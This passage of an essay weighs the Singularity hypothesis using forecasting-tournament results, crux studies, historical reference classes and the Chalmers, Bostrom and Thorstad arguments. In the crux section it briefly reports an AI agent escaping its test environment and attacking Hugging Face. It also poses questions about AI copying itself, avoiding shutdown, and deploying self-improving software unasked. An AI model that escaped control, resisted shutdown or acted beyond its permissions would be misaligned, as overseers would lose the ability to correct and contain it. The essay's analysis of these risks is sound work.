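By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, including four prominent ones about AI. Three were about scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

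| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the superforecasters were further off. Their median date for an Olympiad gold medal was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. If we treat each group as one forecaster, the experts gave each of the four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply these likelihood ratios to get a combined ratio of about 65 in the experts' favor. But anyone who expected slow progress in AI would have missed all four, so the real strength of the evidence lies somewhere between one of these ratios and 65.

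Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, expecting too much progress, and here the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50, and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes, and experts 600,000.

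Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than two simple methods: predicting no change and extending the current trend. These methods did well partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but even the median didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

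### What a missing correlation means

The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the risks up to 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Neither side in the dispute about AI risk can therefore claim that the more accurate short-run forecasters agree with it.

This result counts against the idea that short-run skill carries over strongly to distant questions. If it did, and one side were badly wrong about AI, the best forecasters should have ended up closer to the other side. But the result doesn't show that short-run skill is useless, because the scores measure the relevant skill poorly. Someone who knows a lot about hydrogen prices may know nothing about neural networks. Participants could also score well on many questions by expecting little to change, which doesn't show that they would foresee a sudden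 change.

A correlation can also miss real skill. Suppose the right estimate of some risk is 3 percent, and poor forecasters' answers scatter widely around it while good forecasters' answers stay close. The two groups would have the same median, so the correlation could be zero even though a good forecaster's answer deserved more trust. Researchers could check for this by comparing how widely the answers vary in each group, though good forecasters might give similar answers because they copied one another.

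More of the questions will be settled in 2030, and some are closer to the Singularity hypothesis. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts gave it 9 percent. If he does, both groups will have been badly surprised, the superforecasters more so.

### Do superforecasters' views on AI deserve any weight?

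Some people who work on AI safety think accuracy on near questions doesn't show whose distant forecasts to believe. In an online debate, one of them listed the main reasons for deferring to someone: a good record in exactly the field in question, a profession that strongly selects for being right about it, arguments that hold up when others check them, or much greater intelligence combined with honesty. He thought superforecasters had none of these on AI. They have repeatedly underestimated its progress, and the ones he had talked to mostly argued that new technologies hardly ever threaten humanity's survival. He thought this comparison was wrong because superintelligence would be more like a new species than a new technology. A former employee of a forecasting platform added that many skilled forecasters barely knew the arguments for expecting AI to transform the world and had no interest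 in learning them.

Another participant replied that nobody has a good record on everything the question involves, including regulation and the spread of technology as well as AI. A lack of clear experts would be a reason to trust every view less, including the critic's own. The participant suggested starting from the superforecasters' estimates and then moving towards those of people who have predicted AI better, but the real disagreement is about how far to move.

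The answer probably differs between the five claims. The tournament gives good reason to substantially revise one's view of how fast AI's abilities will grow, which matters most for the early claims. It gives much less reason to do so on claim 5, that the world changes radically as a result, because that also depends on how fast people build factories and change institutions. Both groups expected too much of hydrogen and carbon capture, but the superforecasters came closer. Two climate technologies are a small sample, but given this result, giving the superforecasters no weight looks extreme.

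Superforecasters also change their minds. By spring 2026, those on the institute's newer panel expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts did. Anyone who gives superforecasters less weight because of what they forecast in 2022 should at least use their latest forecasts.

### Paying people to predict other forecasters

Few people would work hard today for a prize that nobody can award until 2100, so the tournament also rewarded participants for accurately predicting each other's forecasts, which the organisers could check at once. A forecaster who knows that the others are careful and trying to be accurate, but doesn't know their answers, should usually expect their forecasts to be near the truth. To predict those forecasts well, she has to think hard about the question herself.

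The method fails when a forecaster knows something the others don't. Suppose she has good evidence that an event is 20 percent likely but expects everyone else to say 2 percent. She will earn more by predicting 2 percent, and she may never share her evidence. The tournament partly made up for this by also paying for persuasive reasons, which gave her an incentive to share what she knew.

Paying forecasters to predict one another's forecasts can't correct a mistake they all share. In 2022, a superforecaster could have predicted perfectly that the others would give AI about a 2 percent chance of reaching gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. She would have earned full marks, even though AI then reached that level.

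Participants who were best at predicting the others' forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This isn't good evidence that the risks are low, because skill at predicting colleagues doesn't seem to be a good substitute for skill at predicting events. The participants who were most accurate on the questions with answers so far did not give lower estimates. A simpler explanation may be that people tend to assume others think as they do. Someone with an unusually high estimate will then guess too high for everyone else, but someone with an unusually low estimate can't be far off, because when most people say 1 percent, a guess can be at most one percentage point too low.

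A good score on this test therefore mainly shows that someone knows what other forecasters think. In Goldman's terms, it is evidence of expertise in the weak sense.

### Looking for cruxes

Another way to make progress on a distant question is to find a crux, a question whose answer would change the mind of at least one side. A good crux for a dispute about 2100 might have an answer by 2030. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an attempt in April and May 2023 to find such cruxes.

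Eleven people who were concerned about AI, including AI safety researchers, debated 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. At the start, the concerned group's median estimate was 25 percent and the sceptics' was 0.1 percent. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued in writing and on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view.

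By the end, the median was 20 percent among the concerned participants and 0.12 percent among the sceptics. The discussions contributed little to even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. Both groups could describe each other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments doesn't explain the disagreement. This weakens the complaint that superforecasters would worry more about AI if they knew the arguments. But the organisers had chosen sceptics who explained their forecasts well, so other superforecasters may know less.

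The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and turned the best into forecasting questions. For each, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and what their risk estimate would then be. The estimate after a "no" follows by arithmetic, because the two possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to the present one:

present estimate = P(yes) × estimate after yes + P(no) × estimate after no

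Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent, thinks a question is 35 percent likely to resolve "yes", and would raise her estimate to 28 percent if it did. A "no" must then lower her estimate to 15.7 percent, so that the average of the two, weighted by their likelihood, is still 20 percent (0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 = 20). Rosenberg and colleagues measured how much the answer to such a question should improve her forecast, as a share of the improvement from learning for certain whether the catastrophe happens. For this question the share would be about 2 percent, similar to the concerned group's best questions.

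The table gives each group's median answers for five of the questions, all with deadlines around 2030.

| Possible crux | Chance of yes: concerned | Chance of yes: sceptics | Risk after yes: concerned | Risk after yes: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| The computing power needed for the best performance on a leading AI test falls a hundredfold within a month | 15% | 2% | 32% | 0.3% |
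| AI, unasked, writes and deploys AI software that is better at writing AI software | 10% | 2% | 30% | 0.21% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| AI provides the key parts of a solution to a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

The first question did the most to reduce disagreement between the two sides, but by the researchers' measure it would remove only about 5 percent of it for a typical pair. In that pair, a sceptic put the risk at 0.2 percent and a concerned participant put it at 22.9 percent. A "yes" would raise the concerned participant's estimate to 30.5 percent and a "no" would lower it to 19.4 percent, while the sceptic's would hardly change. They would therefore disagree more after a "yes" and less after a "no". The median sceptic, by contrast, would raise his estimate tenfold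 after a "yes", but he thought that answer very unlikely.

By the same arithmetic, a consistent sceptic can't expect his estimate to change much. If he puts the risk at 0.1 percent today, he can give at most a one-in-ten chance that new evidence will raise his estimate to 1 percent.

Each side would learn most from whether people in its own camp changed their minds. Of the questions due by 2030, the most informative for the concerned group was whether the five safety researchers would become less worried, and for the sceptics it was whether superforecasters would become more worried. The median sceptic wouldn't change his estimate at all if the safety researchers changed theirs. Learning what those researchers had decided would, on average, push the two sides further apart.

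The second and third questions matter most for the Singularity hypothesis because they describe signs that AI has begun to improve itself quickly. Participants generally agreed that either would be a bad sign, but the concerned group thought them at least five times as likely as the other group did. The groups disagreed about both whether a feedback loop would appear soon and how dangerous it would be. But each question accounted for less than 2 percent of their disagreement about catastrophe.

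### How the cruxes are turning out

The mathematics question now looks settled with a "yes". Its list of problems included the unsolved Millennium Prize Problems, and in 2026 AI produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. The sceptics had thought a "yes" twice as likely as the concerned group had, so they forecast AI progress better on this question. But neither group had said that a "yes" would change its estimate of the risk much, so by their own account these results should barely change their dispute.

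The METR question is harder to settle. The OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face met part of the condition, but a "yes" also requires AI that can copy itself and resist attempts to switch it off. Although a "yes" could come at any time, a "no" can't be confirmed until the end of 2030. The two sides would converge mainly after a "no", so most of the benefit would come only then. That may be too late if AI replaces human AI researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects.

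People may also not react to the answers as they predicted. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that two AI-caused disasters of growing size would raise the risk estimate to 37 percent. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked nearly the same question but called for about an hour's thought, the median answer was 17 percent, below the group's starting estimate. Some participants may have imagined disasters that AI systems could repeat on a larger scale, while others may have imagined disasters that would frighten governments into acting. With only 11 people in each group, the ranking of most questions is uncertain.

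### What the two sides already agree on

The study may be more useful for showing where the two groups disagree than for reducing their disagreement. Both groups expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median probability was 90 percent among sceptics and 88 percent among concerned participants. This prediction is close to claim 1, that people build human-level AI, though with a very distant deadline.

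They disagreed about what would follow. The median date given for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen. The sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would improve more slowly than software. They also thought AI might run short of useful training data, or society might decide not to use powerful AI widely.

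The two groups disagreed just as much about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year by 2070, which would be strong evidence for claim 5. The median concerned participant gave this a 43 percent chance and the median sceptic 2 percent. Participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean for the risk of catastrophe. Ten of the 22 thought it would be a bad sign, because AI would have become very powerful. Eight thought it would be a good sign, often because people would have to be controlling AI well to get so much useful work out of it.

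Much of the dispute arose because the participants compared AI with different past events. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived on their continents. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought it extraordinary to predict that AI would wipe out humanity, while the concerned group thought it extraordinary to expect humans to survive alongside something much smarter.

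## How much can comparison with history tell us?

The sceptics and the concerned participants both used reference classes, which are groups of past cases that people compare with a new case to estimate its probability. This is often called taking the outside view. An inside view starts from the details of the new case instead.

Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* describes Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they answered "1 day before deadline". They would have forecast better by ignoring their plans and assuming they would finish when they usually did. Comparison with the past works here because there are many past essays, the new one resembles them as closely as they resemble one another, and the same habits produce them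 all. There is no such set of past Singularities, so an assessor has to choose a looser comparison, and the answer depends largely on which one they choose.

### Failed prophecies

In the same essay, Yudkowsky answers a blogger who put the Singularity among "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil". The blogger gave such beliefs a success rate of 0 percent and concluded that the Singularity was very unlikely.

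A record of no successes doesn't imply a probability of zero. The mathematician Laplace proposed that after *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). By this rule, the next prophecy would have about a 1 percent chance of coming true after a hundred failed ones, and about a 0.1 percent chance after a thousand.

The larger problem is how the blogger chose the cases. Farming and industry both brought about new worlds, but the blogger's method counts them as successes only if somebody prophesied them. The same reasoning would also have ruled out any invention without a precedent, such as the powered aeroplane in 1900, when every attempt to fly one had failed.

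Comparison with past prophecies is more useful for explaining why people believe in the Singularity. Prophets have often promised deliverance within their listeners' lifetimes, and many people believed them on poor evidence. If the Singularity appeals to people for the same reason, they might believe in it whether or not it was coming, so their belief would be weak evidence that it is. This is a reason to discount believers' testimony but not their arguments. However, the predicted dates in Armstrong and Sotala's database showed little sign of such wishful thinking.

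### Ambitious research goals

A scientific field has also been trying to build human-level AI for decades, and such fields often succeed. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked how likely human-level AI should seem to someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into the field and that nobody has succeeded yet. A prior is a probability held before seeing further evidence. Davidson calls his "semi-informative" because it draws on other research projects but ignores everything about how AI works.

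Davidson treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. By Laplace's rule, 64 failed years from 1956 to 2020 leave a 1 in 66 chance for the next year and a 20 percent chance by the end of 2036. But the rule would also have given researchers a 50 percent chance in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. He therefore starts from a lower first-year chance, 1/*N*. After *n* failures, the chance for the next year is 1/(*N* + *n*). With *N* = 300, this is 1 in 364 after 64 failures, which gives about 4 percent by 2036.

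Davidson chose a starting chance of 1 in 300 after looking at four reference classes. In one, he listed 11 successes of science and technology, which took a median of 75 years. In another, well-known mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled each year. He considers all four arguments weak, and would accept a starting chance anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

Davidson then counted trials by effort instead of years. When each 1 percent increase in the total work done by AI researchers counts as a trial, the chance of human-level AI by 2036 rises to 8 percent. When the trials are increases in the computing power used for the largest AI system, it rises to about 15 percent. Both quantities were growing fast, so many trials would fit into a few years. Davidson combined the three versions, gave an initial 10 percent probability to human-level AI being impossible,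 and estimated an 8 percent chance by 2036 (plausible range 1 to 18 percent) and a 20 percent chance by 2100 (5 to 35 percent).

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to Davidson's method, called the method useless because research has no clear "first trial". Davidson answers that research needn't literally be a series of lottery draws. He got similar results from models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, provided that nobody knows how many steps remain. His results depend far more on the starting chance he chooses than on which of these models he uses.

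The calculation also weakens a common sceptical argument, that people have tried for decades and failed. Sixty-four years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. For the chance of success by 2036 to be as low as about 1 percent, a sceptic would need to have assumed from the outset that success would probably take about a thousand years.

Davidson's figures have dated badly. He deliberately left out everything that AI systems can do, so his isolated person wouldn't know about any of their achievements. He calculated that if human-level AI had not arrived by 2025, the chance of it arriving by 2036 would fall from 8 to 4.6 percent. It hadn't, so his method now gives a lower number than it did in 2021, despite five years of rapid progress. His central estimate also assumed that the most expensive training run by 2036 would use $1 billion of computing, and the cautious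 version of his computing-power calculation assumed only $100 million. Sam Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million.

Davidson's estimate is therefore a starting point for someone who has not yet looked at AI. It also covers only claim 1, that people build human-level AI.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson compared the future with past changes in the speed of economic growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he used estimates of world product, the value of everything the world produces, going back two million years. He found that a few periods of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the one before, fit the estimates well. The table shows his preferred version.

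| Growth mode | When it began to dominate | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | About 150-fold |
| Farming | About 4900 BC | 909 years | About 250-fold |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | About 140-fold |

The row for brains shows the growth of the largest animal brains, because there was no economy to measure. The date for industry is so late because, in Hanson's model, the industrial revolution was a slow transition still under way in 2000, when world product was doubling about every 15 years.

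If the next speed-up resembles one of these three, the economy would then double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson is less sure about the date. One way of comparing the modes gives 1976, 1996 or 2072, and the first two had already passed when he revised the paper in 2000. Another gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. In his illustration, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040.

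Hanson tested the model by fitting it only to data from before 1900. It then predicted that world product would grow 22-fold during the twentieth century, but it actually grew 37-fold. The prediction was too low mainly because the model put the change to industry 40 years too late. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time barely changed. Hanson concluded that his dates were less reliable than his growth rates. However, the world economy had never grown at the estimated industrial rate, doubling every 6.3 years, and later economic data can test whether it does.

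Three speed-ups are a small sample, and one of them wasn't in an economy. The data from before 10,000 BC consist of only two population estimates, mostly from genetics. In another version of his abstract, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

A curve can also fit the past well and still fail to predict the future. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to world population. They titled their paper "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", after the day on which the curve reached infinity. That day passed three weeks ago, with about eight billion people alive. Hanson's model avoids this kind of infinity, but it also extends a pattern without establishing its cause.

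Economists don't agree on why growth sped up. Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* points out that growth may have accelerated continuously, or that a new mode may have begun with industry. David Roodman, who studied the same history for Open Philanthropy, notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, but thinks nobody can be sure that the present one will. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* concludes more modestly that because growth has sped up greatly before, we should assign some probability to its doing so again, even if nobody can explain why. This seems reasonable, and it is enough to answer people who think another jump is absurd.

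But cheap human-level AI might be enough to cause another jump in growth without an intelligence explosion. Hanson's comparison therefore supports claim 5, that the world changes radically, more than claim 4, that AI goes far beyond humans.

### Can history be a guide to something new?

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on a shared blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. Both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century. They disagreed most about whether a single AI, written by programmers, would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

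Hanson's main example was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson argued that if a small group could get far ahead of everyone else by improving its own tools, this team should have had a good chance of doing so. Instead, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

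Yudkowsky replied that comparisons fail when the causes change. He accepted extending Moore's law from 2008 to 2015, because human engineers would still be designing the chips. But if minds that think a million times faster designed them, he would expect faster progress whatever the old trend, though he did not claim to know how much faster. He also pointed to the first molecule that could copy itself. Stars and planets had existed for billions of years before it without any living things, and nobody could have foreseen life by extending that record.

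Hanson answered that every new thing differs from old ones, but only differences relevant to the question matter. To judge how hard a hammer is to carry, people can ignore its colour and compare it with other objects of the same size and weight. He thought growth economics had identified the features that matter for innovation, and that thousands of researchers had tested its concepts over decades. Yudkowsky had worked out his own concepts about intelligence, which few other people had used.

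Yudkowsky's best reply was to ask how Hanson knew which features mattered. People know that a hammer's size and weight affect how hard it is to carry because they can picture carrying it. In the same way, anyone who groups AI with farming and industry already has some idea of what causes growth. The choice of reference class therefore depends on an inside view, even if that view is unstated.

This is a strong objection to treating one comparison as decisive, but Hanson denied doing that. He described inside and outside views as a matter of degree, and gave a 25–50% chance that his series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before. His best point is that people very often think their own case is an exception, as investors did during the dotcom boom. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class*, a post from August 2025, argues that ordinary base rates may not apply to AI. That may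 be true, but the dotcom investors could have said the same about the internet.

The Engelbart comparison gets weaker as AI takes over more of the research. His tools helped people think, but people still had to come up with the ideas. Hanson's point about small insights holds up better, since many laboratories have contributed to modern AI and learned from one another. Neither debater could show that his method had a better record on questions like this one, and Yudkowsky could not think of a past case in which the two methods had conflicted.

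### Would the pattern survive a different history?

Armstrong proposed a test for patterns whose causes nobody understands. The test is to imagine a plausible change to history and check whether the pattern's prediction would still match the outcome. Suppose someone claims that the West was bound to dominate the world four centuries after Martin Luther's protest of 1517. It is easy to imagine the church crushing a similar protest in 1217 and history continuing much as before. The pattern would then have wrongly predicted Western dominance by 1617, so it probably doesn't capture what caused that dominance.

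Armstrong thinks Hanson's model fails the test. A worse climate could have delayed farming for a very long time, and more animals suitable for taming could have made it start earlier. Either change would alter the model's forecast of the next growth mode, though neither has an obvious effect on how hard machine intelligence is to build. The outcome could also change while the pattern of past growth stayed the same. Hanson expected the next mode to come from software copies of human brains. Armstrong suggests that if humans had descended from a hibernating species, their brains might have been easier to preserve and scan, and the copies might have arrived decades earlier.

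Moore's law holds up better when we imagine history going differently. Armstrong supposed that Intel had gone bankrupt early, or that nobody had discovered an important manufacturing technique, and did not think either would clearly have ended the trend. It had already continued through several changes in technology and in what people used computers for.

Readers objected that Armstrong had applied the test less strictly to Moore's law, even though a large asteroid in 1985 would have stopped it. One suggested that the test only measures how much data there is, since Moore's law had gone through about 25 doublings while Hanson had four growth modes. Another noted that people invented farming independently in at least seven places within a few thousand years, which makes the date farming began look less accidental. But the likely reason is that the last ice age had ended, so a different climate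 would probably still have changed the date.

The test casts more doubt on Hanson's dates than on his broader point. In most of the imagined histories, farming and industry still make growth much faster, but earlier or later than they actually did. Moore's law passes the test, but people still design the chips under all of Armstrong's changes. The test therefore doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection that the trend may break once AI does the designing.

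### Is this century likely to be special?

Another argument from history doesn't depend on any particular pattern. Humans have existed for about 3,000 centuries and might exist for thousands more. If there are 10,000 centuries in all, and each is equally likely to be the most important, the chance that it is ours is 1 in 10,000. People who expect the Singularity in the next few decades seem to be claiming that they live in the most important century.

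The usual answer is that the centuries are not equally likely, because this one is already unusual. People have had computers for less than a hundred years, so no earlier century could have produced AI. Economic growth is also far faster than for most of history and can't stay this fast for long. In *The future of growth*, Vinding considers energy use that grows by 2.3 percent a year, or about tenfold each century. Turning all the ordinary matter between the galaxy's stars into new stars and capturing their energy would allow only about 50 more years of such growth. Most centuries, past and future, must therefore have much slower growth than this one.

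Comparison with history shows that the present is unusual, but not that a Singularity is coming. Growth might end by slowing down, a possibility raised by the subtitle of Vinding's essay, "Near-zero growth rates".

Ordinary evidence can also overcome a low starting probability. If a newspaper reports that ticket 4,817 won a lottery with 10,000 tickets, readers rightly believe it, though the chance beforehand was 1 in 10,000. The argument is still a good reason to ask for strong evidence from anyone who predicts a Singularity soon. But it has little bearing on whether one will ever happen, since a Singularity in the year 2400 would still leave this century ordinary.

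### How to use several classes at once

Yudkowsky calls it "reference class tennis" when each side answers the other's comparison with one of its own. To show how easy this is to do, he offered a comparison that suits his own view, with the origin of life and the start of human design. Both changed the world beyond recognition, so the Singularity looks quite natural beside them.

An assessor can avoid much of this by listing the classes before working out what each implies, and by letting someone who disagrees add to the list. Each class needs a rule for membership that a stranger could apply without knowing how the cases turned out. For example, a list of predictions of a new world should include those that came true, even if nobody now thinks of them as prophecies.

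It also helps to match each class to a claim. Davidson's research projects bear on claim 1, and Hanson's growth modes bear mostly on claim 5. No class in this section bears closely on claim 4, because no technology has yet taken over the design of its own successors. An assessor has to judge that claim from arguments and measurements instead.

A comment on *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* suggests looking for cases that belong to several proposed classes at once. For the Singularity, these might be predictions of a dramatically different world that serious scientists were also trying to bring about. Nuclear energy and travel to the Moon came true, but cheap fusion power and factories built from molecular machines have not. Four cases are too few to give a probability, but they are a better comparison than religious prophecies.

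When several classes remain plausible, the assessor can average their answers, weighted by how relevant each class seems. Suppose the assessor puts the chance of another great jump in economic growth by 2100 at 1 percent based on the failed prophecies and 50 percent based on the growth modes. The average is about 26 percent with equal weights, and still about 6 percent if the prophecies get nine times as much weight. No weighting can raise it above 50 percent. To get down to 2 percent, the assessor has to give the prophecies 98 percent of the weight, which requires great confidence in a loose comparison.

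The weights should change as events unfold. Davidson illustrates this with two versions of his model, one giving the first year of AI research a 1 in 10 chance of success and the other a 1 in 100 chance. If both start with equal weight, 64 years without human-level AI reduce the weight of the more optimistic version to 17 percent, because such a long wait was unlikely under that version. The same rule applies to pessimistic comparisons. Someone who in 2020 grouped AI with overhyped technologies, and so expected little from it by 2026, should now give that comparison less weight.

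## Is the argument for an intelligence explosion sound?

No past case resembles claim 4, that the speed-up lasts until AI is far beyond humans, so an assessor has to examine the reasoning behind it. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. The best-known argument for an intelligence explosion is valid, but one of its premises is an empirical claim that nobody has established. Critics give good reasons to doubt that premise but haven't shown it is false.

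### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out Good's reasoning in steps, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step is wrong. He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than any human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

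1. Barring defeaters, people will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades, again barring defeaters.
3. AI+ will likewise lead to AI++ within decades, unless a defeater intervenes.
4. So AI++ will arrive within centuries if there are no defeaters.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. It might be a war, a shortage of energy, a ban on the research, or an AI+'s decision that building a successor was against its interests. Chalmers thinks a lack of will is the most likely defeater. But when he discussed this at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government would not stop the research, because another country might then get there first.

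He gives two arguments for premise 1. The brain seems to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. For premise 2, he argues that people can usually improve a technology soon after inventing it. This isn't true of every way of making intelligence, since people can't have cleverer babies just by getting better at reproduction. But someone who creates AI by machine learning can probably improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

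Premise 3 rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: when intelligence rises by some percentage, skill at designing intelligent systems rises by at least the same percentage. Suppose the first AI+ is 10 percent more intelligent than its designers, and each system can design another that is 10 percent more intelligent than itself. The 49th system would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designers. The thesis only has to hold for enough steps to reach AI++. But if each gain is half the size of the last, as the engineer in the earlier example expected, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent.

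Chalmers also offers a version for people who doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. It assumes that some ability, such as programming, helps a system build successors with more of that ability, and that gains in it come with gains in other abilities people care about, such as doing science. Anil Seth's complaint that current AI is strong at code but weak at common sense bears on the second assumption, because an AI could become an extraordinary programmer without becoming extraordinary at much else.

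The claim that all this would happen quickly needs separate support. One argument for it is the "speed explosion", which Chalmers traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of design work, and AI running on those computers does the work. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the whole infinite series fits within four years. The laws of physics would stop the doubling sooner, but perhaps only after computers had become far faster than any human brain.

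### Bostrom's version

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom put the argument in terms of a rate:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving

Bostrom calls the effort "optimization power" and the difficulty "recalcitrance". If effort grows in step with the AI's intelligence and difficulty stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If difficulty also falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster still. In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months, and would become infinite at 18 months.

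Difficulty here means the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence, so the formula is true by definition. The argument depends on what Bostrom can show about the two quantities. He gives five reasons why difficulty might stay low. Programmers could quickly simplify the first emulation of a human brain. AI could learn from much more text, such as the whole Library of Congress. It could run on better hardware. A single insight about software might be enough. Or AI might become good enough at general reasoning to work on improving itself.

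### The burden of proof

The most detailed reply is the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but gives five reasons to doubt that its intelligence would then grow as fast as the hypothesis requires.

Thorstad begins with the burden of proof. A claim with a low starting probability needs extraordinary evidence, and he thinks the hypothesis is such a claim because even exponential growth is often too slow for it. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would still take 20 years. Most advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a definite date. Von Foerster's population curve had this shape, but population growth then slowed.

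Thorstad's principle is right. Someone who starts at 1 percent needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 just to reach 50 percent. But the starting probability depends on how much the hypothesis claims. *rebooting the singularity*, a 2025 forum post, introduces a paper in which Tom Davidson and a co-author separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. The abstract of a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, similarly calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but a shorter burst of self-improvement credible.

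Thorstad calls this backpedalling. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an Into AI Safety podcast episode recorded in October 2025, he describes the weak version as only the claim that AI will grow, without accelerating, until it reaches AGI. He says this is an entirely different claim that needs a separate discussion. If his description is accurate, he is right, and evidence for the weak version does little to support claim 4.

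But rejecting hyperbolic growth is not always a retreat. In 2010, Chalmers already wrote that an intelligence explosion counts as a singularity whether or not anything goes to infinity, and he allowed decades for the last step. A thousandfold increase in 20 years would be enough for him. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity. The burden of proof that Thorstad places on the hypothesis is therefore heaviest for a version that Chalmers, one of his two main opponents, never needed.

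Chalmers thinks believers in an intelligence explosion have to argue that no obstacle will stop it, and sceptics have to say which obstacle will. But an assessor still needs to estimate how likely an explosion is, whoever has the burden of proof.

### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond. People catch the easy fish first, so each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

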